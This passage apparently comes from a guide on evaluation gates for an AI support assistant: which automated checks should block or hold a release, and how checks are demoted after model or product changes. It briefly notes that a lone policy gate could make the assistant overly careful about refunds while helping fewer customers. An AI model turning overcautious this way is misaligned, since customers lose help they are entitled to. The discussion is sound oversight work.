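The support company could make the checks on refund policy and unauthorised promises binding, because both are based on written policy and mistakes are expensive. The other two checks, whether the reply deals with what the customer asked and whether it is polite, could stay at the hold or warning stage. With only two binding checks, the gate would produce fewer false fails, but the company would need a new threshold.

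The most stable checks may not be the most important. It is easier to agree on whether a reply contradicts the refund policy than on whether it solved the customer's problem. If only the policy check can stop a release, engineers with a blocked build will work on passing it, and the assistant may become very careful about refunds while helping fewer customers. In the cloud-security study, the coverage question was also vague but important.

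An important but unsettled check belongs at the hold stage, where a failure delays the release until a reviewer has read the conversations. If failures were only logged, engineers would feel too little pressure to fix the problem. The reviewer's decisions also serve as labels for improving the check.

Checks should also be able to move back from block to hold. eCFR requires CMS to remove a measure that has low statistical reliability, or one that no longer matches good health outcomes because clinical guidelines have changed. Chrome for Developers advises teams to realign a judge whenever they update its underlying model or fundamentally change the product's features. In either case, the support company could return the affected checks to hold until its expert has labelled new conversations and measured the judge's errors again.
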